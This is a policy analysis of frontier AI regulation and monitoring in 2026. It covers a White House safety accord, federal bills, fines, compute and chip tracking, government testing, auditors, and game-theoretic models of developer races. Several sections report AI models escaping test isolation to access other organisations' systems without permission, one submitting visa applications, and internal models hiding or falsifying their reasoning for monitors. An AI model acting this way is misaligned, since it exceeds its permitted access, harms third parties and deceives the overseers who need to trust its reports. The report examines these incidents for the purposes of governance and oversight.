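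The small number of developers probably helped here. Officials needed to reach only two companies in June, and they could deal with each model separately. An informal process like this would be hard to run for forty developers releasing models every month.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six companies signed a two-page safety agreement. Most reports call it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, though Duball reported its name as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the company signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Later statements list xAI's owner, SpaceX, in place of xAI. Amazon and Microsoft, which also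 train models, did not sign.

Companies that train and deploy frontier models should, under the accord, have four layers of control:

- Internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. These cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from hacking into systems or using them in unintended ways.
- An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
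- An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and makes sure the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The language on hacking followed a series of embarrassing disclosures. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents.

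The accord asks for little that is new on paper. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, notes that the companies had already adopted several of the practices and that existing safeguards don't always work. In one case, an OpenAI model got around a mechanism meant to isolate it from the web and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

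On the day of the signing, Trump also issued an executive order directing federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The order did not make the accord legally binding. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

The accord originally had no deadlines. The companies set some on 3 December at a meeting with the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which is chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. According to a White House statement reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce how they plan to put the technical controls in place. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by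 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

These dates make it easier to check whether a company has kept its promises. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December, as agreed, and release several models before the first audit report. Each company also chooses its own auditor and writes its own minimum standards, and none faces a penalty for missing a date.

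A coalition of advocacy groups had predicted this weakness two weeks before the signing, in a letter to Senate leaders published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). They wrote that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to" and asked for mandatory independent audits and government-set standards.

The accord has some advantages over a state law. It applies to six of the most important companies in the industry, it took effect immediately, and it commits their chief executives personally and publicly. If one company hires no auditor, the other five and the press will notice. It is much less certain how much that matters to a company with a lead worth billions of dollars.

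### Three federal bills

In early December, Congress was considering three serious bills on frontier AI: FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues judge SAFE AI the strongest of the three.

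| | FRONTIER (revised) | MONITOR | SAFE AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Trahan (Democrat) | Sen. Schiff (Democrat) | Reps. Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats), Rep. Maloy (Republican) |
| Who evaluates models | Independent private organisations | Independent private organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Before release | No licence needed | Developer needs approval | Government tests the model and can block it |
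| Safety standards | No binding federal standards | Conditions for a licence | Models must meet standards set by the government |

FRONTIER is the clearest example of a law that uses concentration, because it imposes more duties on larger developers. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the first version in July. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) describes three tiers. Any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on the model at release and report serious incidents. A company with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years must also publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit. A company with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in development spending must let a licensed private verifier assess its work continuously,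 with access to unredacted records at any time.

A company that spent $3 billion on AI development over three years and earned $200 million would need a yearly audit but no permanent verifier. Anthropic would be in the top tier, since it spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and future models in the first half of 2026 alone. A drawback of requiring both spending and revenue is that a rich laboratory that sells nothing would avoid the heavier duties, however capable its models become.

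The July version would also have given the Commerce Secretary an emergency power to suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding in writing that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would have expired after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the developer could have demanded a hearing at which the Secretary had to justify the order. This would have been the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model on those grounds. It would have strengthened the government's legal authority but also limited it, since officials could no longer have relied on export controls or informal requests to deal with such risks.

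The July version would also have stopped states from adding their own rules on frontier safety reporting and audits. Trahan's revised version drops that restriction, and Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill.

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. It would create a licensing system that requires approval for each advanced model. Hashim and colleagues note that this would in effect put the administration's current practice into law. The main difference would be that a developer could know the requirements and challenge a refusal.

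The SAFE AI Act would place federal evaluators inside the companies to test models before the developers release them or use them internally. Testing before internal use matters because a developer may use its best model for its own research long before releasing it. The bill would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities, limit the computing and other inputs used to build them, and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions.

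When the sponsors published an outline of their AI safety bill in November, Rep. Sara Jacobs said that "No industry gets to police itself" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The bill's main weakness is that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, although the power to issue emergency orders would start almost at once. If Congress passed the bill in the spring of 2027, government evaluators might not start work until the autumn of 2028.

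Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which would make blocking a model much harder. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, explains that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block a model, and the court would not have to defer to the department or to outside evaluators. The court would have to weigh the harm an order would do to the developer and its users. After criticism, the company said it would revise parts of the draft.

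### How large a fine has to be

The few companies these laws apply to are so large that fixed fines are nearly meaningless. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, or about $185 million a day. At that rate, it takes in $1 million, the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53, in about eight minutes.

A developer's incentive to break a rule also grows with its size. Suppose a developer with Anthropic's revenue has a new model that will raise sales by 10 per cent, and that skipping a required test lets it release the model 14 days sooner. The extra sales, at $18.5 million a day, come to about $259 million. If serving customers costs 15 cents per dollar of revenue, as it did at Anthropic in the first half of the year, the developer gains about $220 million.

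In this example, a fine below $220 million leaves cheating profitable even if the regulator catches every breach. SB 53's $1 million is far below that. Under the July version of FRONTIER, a developer that broke an ordinary rule could face up to $1 million per violation per day, or $14 million over the two weeks. The maximum for disobeying an emergency order is $10 million a day, or $140 million. That is still less than the gain, but the bill also makes wilful disobedience a crime, which executives may fear more than a fine.

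A fine set as a share of revenue grows with the company. A fine of three per cent of Anthropic's revenue would be about $2 billion, at the third quarter's annual rate of $68 billion. Such a fine would deter the developer in the example if the regulator caught more than about one breach in nine.

The European cap is based on the previous year's turnover, however, which makes a large difference for a company growing this fast. Anthropic had about $2.6 billion in revenue in the first three quarters of 2025. Even if it earned as much again in the fourth quarter, a fine imposed in 2026 could not exceed about $160 million, which is less than the gain from cheating. In 2027 the cap would probably be $1.5 billion or more, because it would be based on 2026 revenue.

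A developer that breaks a rule could lose customers or face lawsuits as well as fines, and a regulator might count dozens of separate violations. A power to block a release works differently, because it prevents the developer from profiting by releasing a model early. Anthropic took both its new models offline in June within days of the Commerce Department's directive, a result that no fine in the American state laws could have produced.

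### Too many firms or too little law?

The administration could not impose federal safety requirements because it had no statute that let it set safety standards, order audits and fine companies for ignoring them. The number of companies was not the main obstacle. On one day in September the White House got six companies to sign the same commitments, and two months later all six accepted the same deadlines. If Congress had passed a law, it could have applied it to the leading American developers just as quickly.

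*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found in mid-September that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. Senators were then negotiating a bill that would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Those talks had stalled by the morning of the accord (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Republican senators also blocked attempts that month to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The disputes were over how strict the rules should be and whether states could add their own, and having only five or six companies to regulate did little to settle either.

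The administration had some legal authority through export controls, which let officials pull Anthropic's models from the market. But export controls are a poor substitute for safety law, because they do not let officials require a developer to test for dangerous abilities, report incidents or keep a human in charge of automated research.

If Congress does act, staffing could become the next obstacle, because even five developers may release more models than a small agency can examine properly. Concentration may also have helped keep the law weak, by giving a few rich companies both the motive and the means to lobby against stronger rules. Congress would still have to fix the shortage of legal authority, even if concentration is partly to blame for it.

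Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, which improves the bills' chances of reaching a vote. But Trump can veto them, and he has resisted new safety rules while endorsing self-policing. Unless he changes his mind or Congress overrides him, state laws, the accord and the administration's unpublished review process will probably remain the main American limits on frontier developers until at least 2029.

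## Does concentration make developers easier to monitor?

Concentration makes the biggest training runs easier to notice, and it lets a government testing centre cover most of the frontier with five agreements. It does little to help regulators learn how well a company protects its models, what has gone wrong there, or what its unreleased models can do. For that, they need the company's cooperation or a legal right to inspect.

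The table lists five things a regulator would want to observe and who could see each of them in December 2026.

| What to observe | Who can see it | What gives them access |
|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | The developer and its cloud supplier; the European Commission, for models above its threshold | Contracts; the EU AI Act |
| Safety test results | The developer; American and British government testers, for models it shares | Mostly voluntary agreements |
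| Security against theft | The developer; the public sees an outline | California's SB 53 requires the outline |
| Incidents | The developer; California, the Commission or the White House once it reports | State and European law; a federal instruction with no stated penalty |
| Models used only inside the company | The developer; California gets summaries of the risks; American testers see some | SB 53; voluntary agreements |

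### Large training runs are hard to hide

The idea that governments can regulate AI through computing power owes much to a 2024 paper by Girish Sastry and colleagues, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Training a frontier model takes thousands of physical chips, which very few companies make and which officials can count and withhold. Data and algorithms are harder to control because anyone can copy them in seconds.

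Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compared the AI supply chain with the one for nuclear technology. Each of the sensitive goods covered by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three. Belfield also projected that a training run of 2 × 10^29 operations, possible by 2030, would use tens of millions of chips and 5 gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people. He expected only five to ten companies to matter, each able to do one or two frontier training runs a year, so regulators would have at most about 20 runs a year to monitor.

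A run that only just crosses the legal threshold is much less conspicuous. Suppose a chip like Nvidia's H100 sustains 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. It performs about 3.5 × 10^21 operations in 100 days, so a run of 10^26 operations in that time takes about 29,000 chips. That would have been the largest run in the world when Belfield wrote, but 29,000 chips are now about 1.5 per cent of the H100 equivalents that Broadcom alone shipped in the third quarter of 2026.

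The size of a data centre also shows only how much computing a developer could do. The same chips can be used to answer customers' questions, run small experiments or train a new model. Belfield therefore suggested that auditors receive detailed but anonymised usage reports from the largest data centres. He also described a 2023 proposal by Yonadav Shavit for checking chips directly. An auditor sends cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that responds late may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns nothing about the content of the computation.

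This method would suit an industry with a few huge sites. If a fraction f of a site's chips are secretly in use, the chance that n random puzzles find at least one of them is

1 − (1 − f)^n.

If 1 per cent of a data centre's chips are in secret use, an auditor who sends 300 puzzles will find at least one of those chips about 95 per cent of the time, whether the site has 50,000 chips or a million. But the auditor would need permission to send the puzzles, and no American law requires a data centre to accept them.

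American officials have less information about AI developers than they did in 2024. An executive order by President Biden required companies to notify the government of frontier training runs and large data centres, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The EU still requires developers to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the AI Act's compute threshold.

Belfield acknowledged that the approach would weaken if developers learned to spread training across scattered sites or found much more efficient algorithms. Distillation already lets a company cheaply copy part of a stronger model's ability, and such a run may never approach a threshold.

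### Chip tracking

If chips are the scarce input, a government could track them from the factory. Belfield proposed a registry with a unique number for every advanced chip, records of each change of ownership and random audits. Such a registry would be fairly easy to start because there are only a few chip designers and one main manufacturer.

The United States has instead regulated who may use the chips. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), describes a rule that took effect on 19 November and requires a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Until then, a Chinese developer could rent Nvidia chips abroad without importing any. American officials should learn more from licence applications about who rents large amounts of computing overseas, at least where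 the operators are honest, but the applications don't cover what OpenAI or Google trains in the United States.

Smuggling shows how unreliable hardware tracking still is. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. If all 140,000 were H100-class chips, they would be enough for almost five of the 100-day runs in the example above. A working registry would have narrowed the range of estimates, though it might show only that a chip had gone missing, and not where it was.

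Hardware tracking is better at confirming what a cooperative company has declared than at finding a hidden project. Chip smuggling is less of a problem for monitoring the leading American developers, because they can buy chips openly.

### What government testers see, and whether companies can refuse

The main American testing body is CAISI, part of the Commerce Department. CAISI announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined on 5 May 2026, but Meta is not among the five.

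NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes agreements that let CAISI test models before and after release, in classified settings if necessary, with a focus on abilities that matter to national security. Developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, so testers can see what a model could do for someone who got past its protections. By May CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

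This kind of arrangement is practical when there are few developers, because for each company officials have to settle confidentiality terms, set up secure access and learn how the systems behave.

CAISI is very small, however. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press investigation, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent that much on computing for research and future models every four and a half hours. CAISI's director lost the job in April, days after getting it, and the successor resigned after a few months. The centre has stopped publishing its findings. Two former officials said staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this will lead to political interference with the results, although others think it could bring the centre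 more money and influence.

The June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), created a separate process for cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified benchmark to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", and developers may then submit those models for the 30-day review. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House finalised the framework on 3 August without disclosing the testing metrics.

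An American developer can formally refuse all of this, because the agreements with CAISI are voluntary and, under section 3(c), the order does not authorise officials to create a mandatory licence or permit. But a company that refuses has to consider that the administration used export controls to restrict Anthropic's models in June.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has more money but less power over developers. It tests the most advanced models for dangerous abilities and misuse risks, usually before their release. *From Turing to Tomorrow* reports that Britain set up the institute to monitor risks but had not regulated frontier development by mid-2025, so AISI depended on companies' willingness to share.

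Britain's access to new models for testing came into doubt in September 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from Britain's AISI until American authorities had tested them. A senior American official said this was the policy for every new frontier model. The administration had reportedly dropped the request by 11 October, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026).

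The episode shows that even a small number of developers can be hard for other governments to monitor if they are all in one country. All five leading developers are American, so the US government can decide what every other government sees. If two of the five were British or French, AISI would still have had access to some frontier models after Washington's request.

### Incidents come to light when developers report them

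A government can also learn from accidents, but usually only after the developer has noticed them. On 8 October 2026, Anthropic told the State Department that one of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September. The department processed none of the applications and found no damage to its systems. But it had held the evidence for months, apparently without knowing that an AI model had written them.

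The next day the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, the White House task force on AI, said that notifying the government and repairing the damage were "not optional" for any AI company, but they named no penalty. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, will build a reporting system meant to give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards. The task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting on 15 October.

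European law is firmer. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act required OpenAI to report the incident in which its model broke into Hugging Face's systems, but that it may not cover future incidents.

When there are only a few developers, officials can more easily tell whom to call and compare one company's reports with another's. This does not help them find an incident that a developer has missed or hidden. California's 15-day deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident, so a company that monitors its models poorly will have less to report than a careful one. A regulator who counts reports without inspecting the monitoring could punish the more careful company.

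### Models that stay inside the company

The strongest models are the hardest for outsiders to see. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. They said that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees doubt these can be released safely. Some employees want the companies to keep future frontier models for internal use, and others want them to stop training new ones.

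Most outside checks depend on a planned release. The June order, for example, sets its 30-day period by counting back from the date a developer plans to share a model with trusted partners. If the company never shares the model, the period never begins, even if the company uses the model every day to write code and run research. CAISI has tested some unreleased models, but with the companies' consent. Under SB 53, developers give California their own summaries of the risks from internal use. In Congress, the SAFE AI bill would put federal evaluators inside the companies before internal use begins.

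Keeping a model internal prevents customers from misusing it, but thieves could still steal it, and it could still act against its developer's wishes. The visa applications came from a test model, and an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Belfield noted in 2024 that no company met the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, at which a developer could probably stop criminal gangs or disloyal staff. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased models, but only an inspection or a simulated attack can establish whether the protections work.

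Even an evaluator with full access may be misled. According to Mills's sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for human monitors. Testing such models takes time, specialised skill and a lot of computing power, and developers have most of each. An agency with $10 million would have to borrow a developer's tools and rely on its staff to explain the results.

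Employees may be the best independent source of information about a developer. SB 53 protects certain workers who report catastrophic risks to the authorities, and Mills's article shows that many insiders are willing to talk, at least anonymously. With five frontier developers, a regulator can get to know the staff of each, but an engineer who speaks out has only four others to work for.

### Who pays the auditor?

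Outside auditors could fill some of these gaps, and the White House accord requires each signatory to appoint one, though it sets no deadline for finishing an audit. The company chooses and pays its auditor, which creates a conflict of interest. Financial auditors have the same conflict, but it is worse when there are few clients.

Suppose an audit firm has three frontier developers as its only clients, all paying the same fee. If one leaves over a harsh report, the firm loses a third of its income. In an industry with forty developers, it might have twenty clients, and losing one would cost it 5 per cent. A large accounting firm would depend less on any single AI client, but it would have to hire people who understand frontier models.

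One remedy is to use assessors whom the developers do not pay. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the classified process in the June order. It objects that the NSA director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch a mistake. The centres already have secure facilities and staff with experience of AI and cybersecurity, and their contracts restrict outside work.

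Government-funded auditors would be independent of the developers but not of the government, whose officials might want a favourable result for an American company. The White House's tighter control of CAISI raises this concern. A levy on developers, with a regulator assigning the auditors, would stop companies from choosing their own auditor. This system would be simple to run with five or six companies, but it would need a law.

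### Access that needs a law

Concentration makes the very largest training runs easier for a regulator to see, and it makes regular testing affordable. But nearly all the evidence about security, incidents and internal models is inside the company. If developers withhold that evidence, having fewer companies to monitor does not help a regulator that lacks the legal powers to obtain it.

The European Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model and evaluate it if the developer's documents are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying, and it can fine a developer that refuses. These powers mainly cover models that a company places on the European market, so a model that an American developer uses only internally probably falls outside them.

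Once a government has the legal right to inspect AI developers, concentration makes that right easier to use, because a small team of inspectors can cover every leading developer. The inspectors would still need the skill to understand what they saw, and the government would have to compete with the developers to hire people with that skill.

Belfield suggested another way to obtain access, by letting only developers that accept oversight accumulate large numbers of advanced chips. The threat of withholding chips would be credible while they are scarce and few companies make them, but weaker against a developer that already has enough for its next model.

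## Can a few developers agree among themselves to put safety first?

A few developers can keep an agreement on safety if each quickly finds out when another breaks it, and if breaking it brings only a temporary gain. Both conditions are doubtful for frontier AI. In 2026 the heads of several leading companies said they would like the industry to slow down, and one company delayed a training run on its own. By early December, though, no frontier developers had announced an agreement to limit the pace of development.

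### How rivals keep an agreement

Economists study such agreements as repeated games, in which the same firms face the same choice many times and can react to each other's past choices. Suppose n identical developers agree to run costly safety tests before every release. While all of them test, they split the market's total profit of Π per period equally, so each earns Π/n. A developer that skips the tests releases its model earlier and takes the whole market for one period, earning Π. Its rivals then stop testing too, and competition reduces everyone's profit to zero.

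Let δ be what a dollar of profit next period is worth today. Keeping the agreement forever is worth

Π/n + δΠ/n + δ²Π/n + … = (Π/n) / (1 − δ).

Breaking it is worth Π once and nothing afterwards. A developer therefore keeps the agreement if (Π/n) / (1 − δ) ≥ Π, which simplifies to

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

The threshold is 0.67 for three developers, 0.83 for six and 0.92 for twelve. Developers in larger groups need to be more patient because each one's share of the joint profit is smaller, while the reward for cheating stays the same.

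A period here is the time the other developers take to notice a breach and respond. If a company values next year's profit at 90 per cent of this year's, and its rivals take a year to notice and respond, δ is 0.9 and an agreement among six developers can hold. If they take two years, δ falls to 0.81, which is too low for six developers but high enough for three.

The calculation also assumes that the game has no known end. If the developers knew which period was the last, each would cheat then, because nobody could punish it afterwards. Expecting this, each would also cheat in the period before, and so on back to the first period, and the agreement would never hold.

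Real developers also differ in size and ability, and one that has fallen behind has less to lose by breaking an agreement. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested this with pairs of people who repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Falling behind made players more likely to choose unsafe development.

### When one breach wins for good

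The most fragile assumption is that a cheater's advantage lasts only one period. If a developer instead gets so far ahead by skipping precautions that nobody ever catches up, it earns Π in every period, n times what it would earn by keeping the agreement. Cheating is then more profitable however patient the developer is, because the others can never punish it.

The more realistic case lies in between. Let q be the chance that a breach wins the market permanently. Breaking the agreement is now worth Π + qδΠ/(1 − δ), and the condition for keeping it becomes

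δ × (1 − q) ≥ 1 − 1/n.

With a discount factor δ of 0.9, three developers can sustain an agreement as long as q is below about 26 per cent. For six developers, the limit falls to about 7 per cent, and twelve cannot sustain an agreement even if q is zero. Even perfectly patient developers would cheat if q were above 1/n, where n is the number of developers.

Nobody knows how large q is. OpenAI lost most of its early lead in business sales within about a year, which suggests that leads in AI have not been permanent so far. But q would rise if AI sped up AI research enough to make leads hard to close.

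### What more teams and more information do to a race

Only profit is at stake in the repeated game. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a single race to build the first powerful AI, in which the winner's AI might cause a disaster. Each of n teams has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

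Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures hostility. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When μ is high, capability largely decides the race, so shortcuts do little to help a team win.

The simplest case is one in which teams know nobody's capability, including their own. Each then wins with probability 1/n. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it. But the cut also makes its own AI more dangerous if it wins, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

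s = μ / (e × n),

so the risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. More teams mean more risk, because each is less likely to win and so less likely to suffer from its own shortcuts.

If teams know one another's capabilities, the strongest team always wins, but it takes only as much care as its lead allows. With e = 1, a leader 0.3 ahead of the runner-up chooses a safety level of 0.3, which leaves a 70 per cent risk of disaster. A close race is therefore very dangerous. The table applies the formulas to a race with μ = 2 and e = 1.

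| What teams know | Risk with 2 teams | 3 teams | 5 teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 33% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 50% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 53% | 67% |

Lower hostility helps a great deal. Among five teams that know nobody's capability, halving e cuts the risk from 60 to 20 per cent.

The model has two exceptions. First, when teams know only their own capability, adding teams can lower the risk, because only weak teams gamble and the winner is less likely to be weak. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 per cent to 1.3 per cent. Second, when hostility is low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 0.5, the risk is 42 per cent when all capabilities are public and 56 per cent when each team knows only its own.

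*To regulate or not* (2019), which studies a similar race, adds a simpler reason to worry about having more developers. A larger group is more likely to include at least one unsafe team, and that team then wins. If each developer independently has a 10 per cent chance of being reckless, the chance that at least one is reckless is 27 per cent with three developers, 47 per cent with six and 72 per cent with twelve.

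### Does a dominant developer take more care?

Korinek and Vipra's argument that concentration may improve safety depends on who bears the harm. Suppose skipping a precaution saves a developer $3 billion but adds 10 percentage points to the chance of an accident that would cost the industry $100 billion in lost sales and new restrictions. Skipping it then raises the industry's expected loss by $10 billion. A developer with 60 per cent of the industry bears $6 billion of that, more than it would save, so it takes the precaution, while one with 15 per cent bears only $1.5 billion and skips it.

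An agreement among a few developers works only for harm that the industry shares. If a faulty model hurts only its own customers, a small developer may be more careful than a monopolist, whose customers have nowhere else to go. Even a monopolist ignores losses to the public unless the law makes it pay for them.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) roughly quantifies the argument. The model covers the period from the first AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making models more capable. A catastrophe at any laboratory ruins all of them, and arriving early improves a laboratory's chance of winning a commercial prize. The laboratories in the table always spend 5 per cent of their computing power on safety.

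| | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two laboratories racing | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing | 15 months | 81% |
| Three under a common speed rule | 69 months | 6% |

In the model, competition for the prize causes more of the problem than each laboratory counting only its own share of the harm. If each of the three laboratories counted all the danger from its own research but still competed for the prize, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 33 per cent. If the prize no longer depended on speed but each laboratory still counted only a third of the danger, the chance would fall to 12 per cent. A dominant developer would therefore be much safer if it had no close rival, but only somewhat safer if a rival were close behind, even with a large share of the market.

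These figures are illustrations. The 75 per cent comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of the competition so that three laboratories would race at the assumed speed, so the model is not evidence that developers do race. It does support two conclusions about agreements. One laboratory that slows down achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow only part of the way. And raising the share of computing power that every laboratory devotes to safety from 5 to 25 per cent lowers the risk only from 75 to 54 per cent, because the laboratories respond by racing faster. Gan therefore expects the White House accord, which covers safety checks but not speed, to leave the race as fast as before.

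In Gan's model, publishing every research finding immediately would slow laboratories as much as a common rule would, because none could get ahead. Gan acknowledges that in practice publication takes time, laboratories would keep some work private, and foreign rivals would also read the findings.

### When shared danger holds an agreement together

Developers that fear a disaster may restrain themselves without outside enforcement. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a model in which two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate. If a firm's AI gets too far ahead of safety research, a disaster can end both firms' profits. When the danger is small, the firms always race. When it is large, racing is no longer stable, and they can settle into a pace that safety research can match. At intermediate levels of danger, either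 outcome can persist, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

An earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), examines what happens if a firm that stops cannot start again. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a predictable point, because each knows that its rival will see it stop and prefer to stop too. If firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, they may never stop, in which case disaster is certain. A firm also has no reason to stop first if it thinks its rival will probably never stop.

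Armstrong and his co-authors found that information about rivals makes a race more dangerous, while Fudenberg and Koh found that it usually makes restraint easier. The results differ because the teams in Armstrong's model choose their safety only once, so they can use the information only to respond to how close a rival is. Firms that choose repeatedly can use it to reward restraint and punish cheating. Frontier developers are closer to the second case, as they release models every few months and watch one another constantly.

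Developers cannot watch the models their rivals keep inside the company. Fudenberg and Koh found that the longer a firm can hide its new capabilities, the bigger the lead it can build before its rival reacts, and the more tempting it is to cheat. But faster detection is not always better. *Racing to Ruin* includes cases in which fast detection means each firm loses little by waiting for proof that the other has stopped, so neither stops first.

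*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, lists five things that make developers more likely to cooperate: trust that others will do the same, a large benefit if everyone cooperates, a small loss for a company that cooperates alone, a small gain for one that cheats, and a bad result for everyone if nobody cooperates. A standards body could build trust by letting developers check on one another. Reducing the gain from cheating is much harder when the reward is leadership of a market worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

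### What developers did in 2026

At the World Economic Forum in January, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Likewise, in Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm prefers to stop only if the other does.

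By late July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement about the danger that automated AI research could outrun people's ability to understand or control it. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that they worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. By late September, more than 1,300 people had signed, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. No company wanted to slow down alone, so instead of asking any company to do so, the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing the whole frontier.

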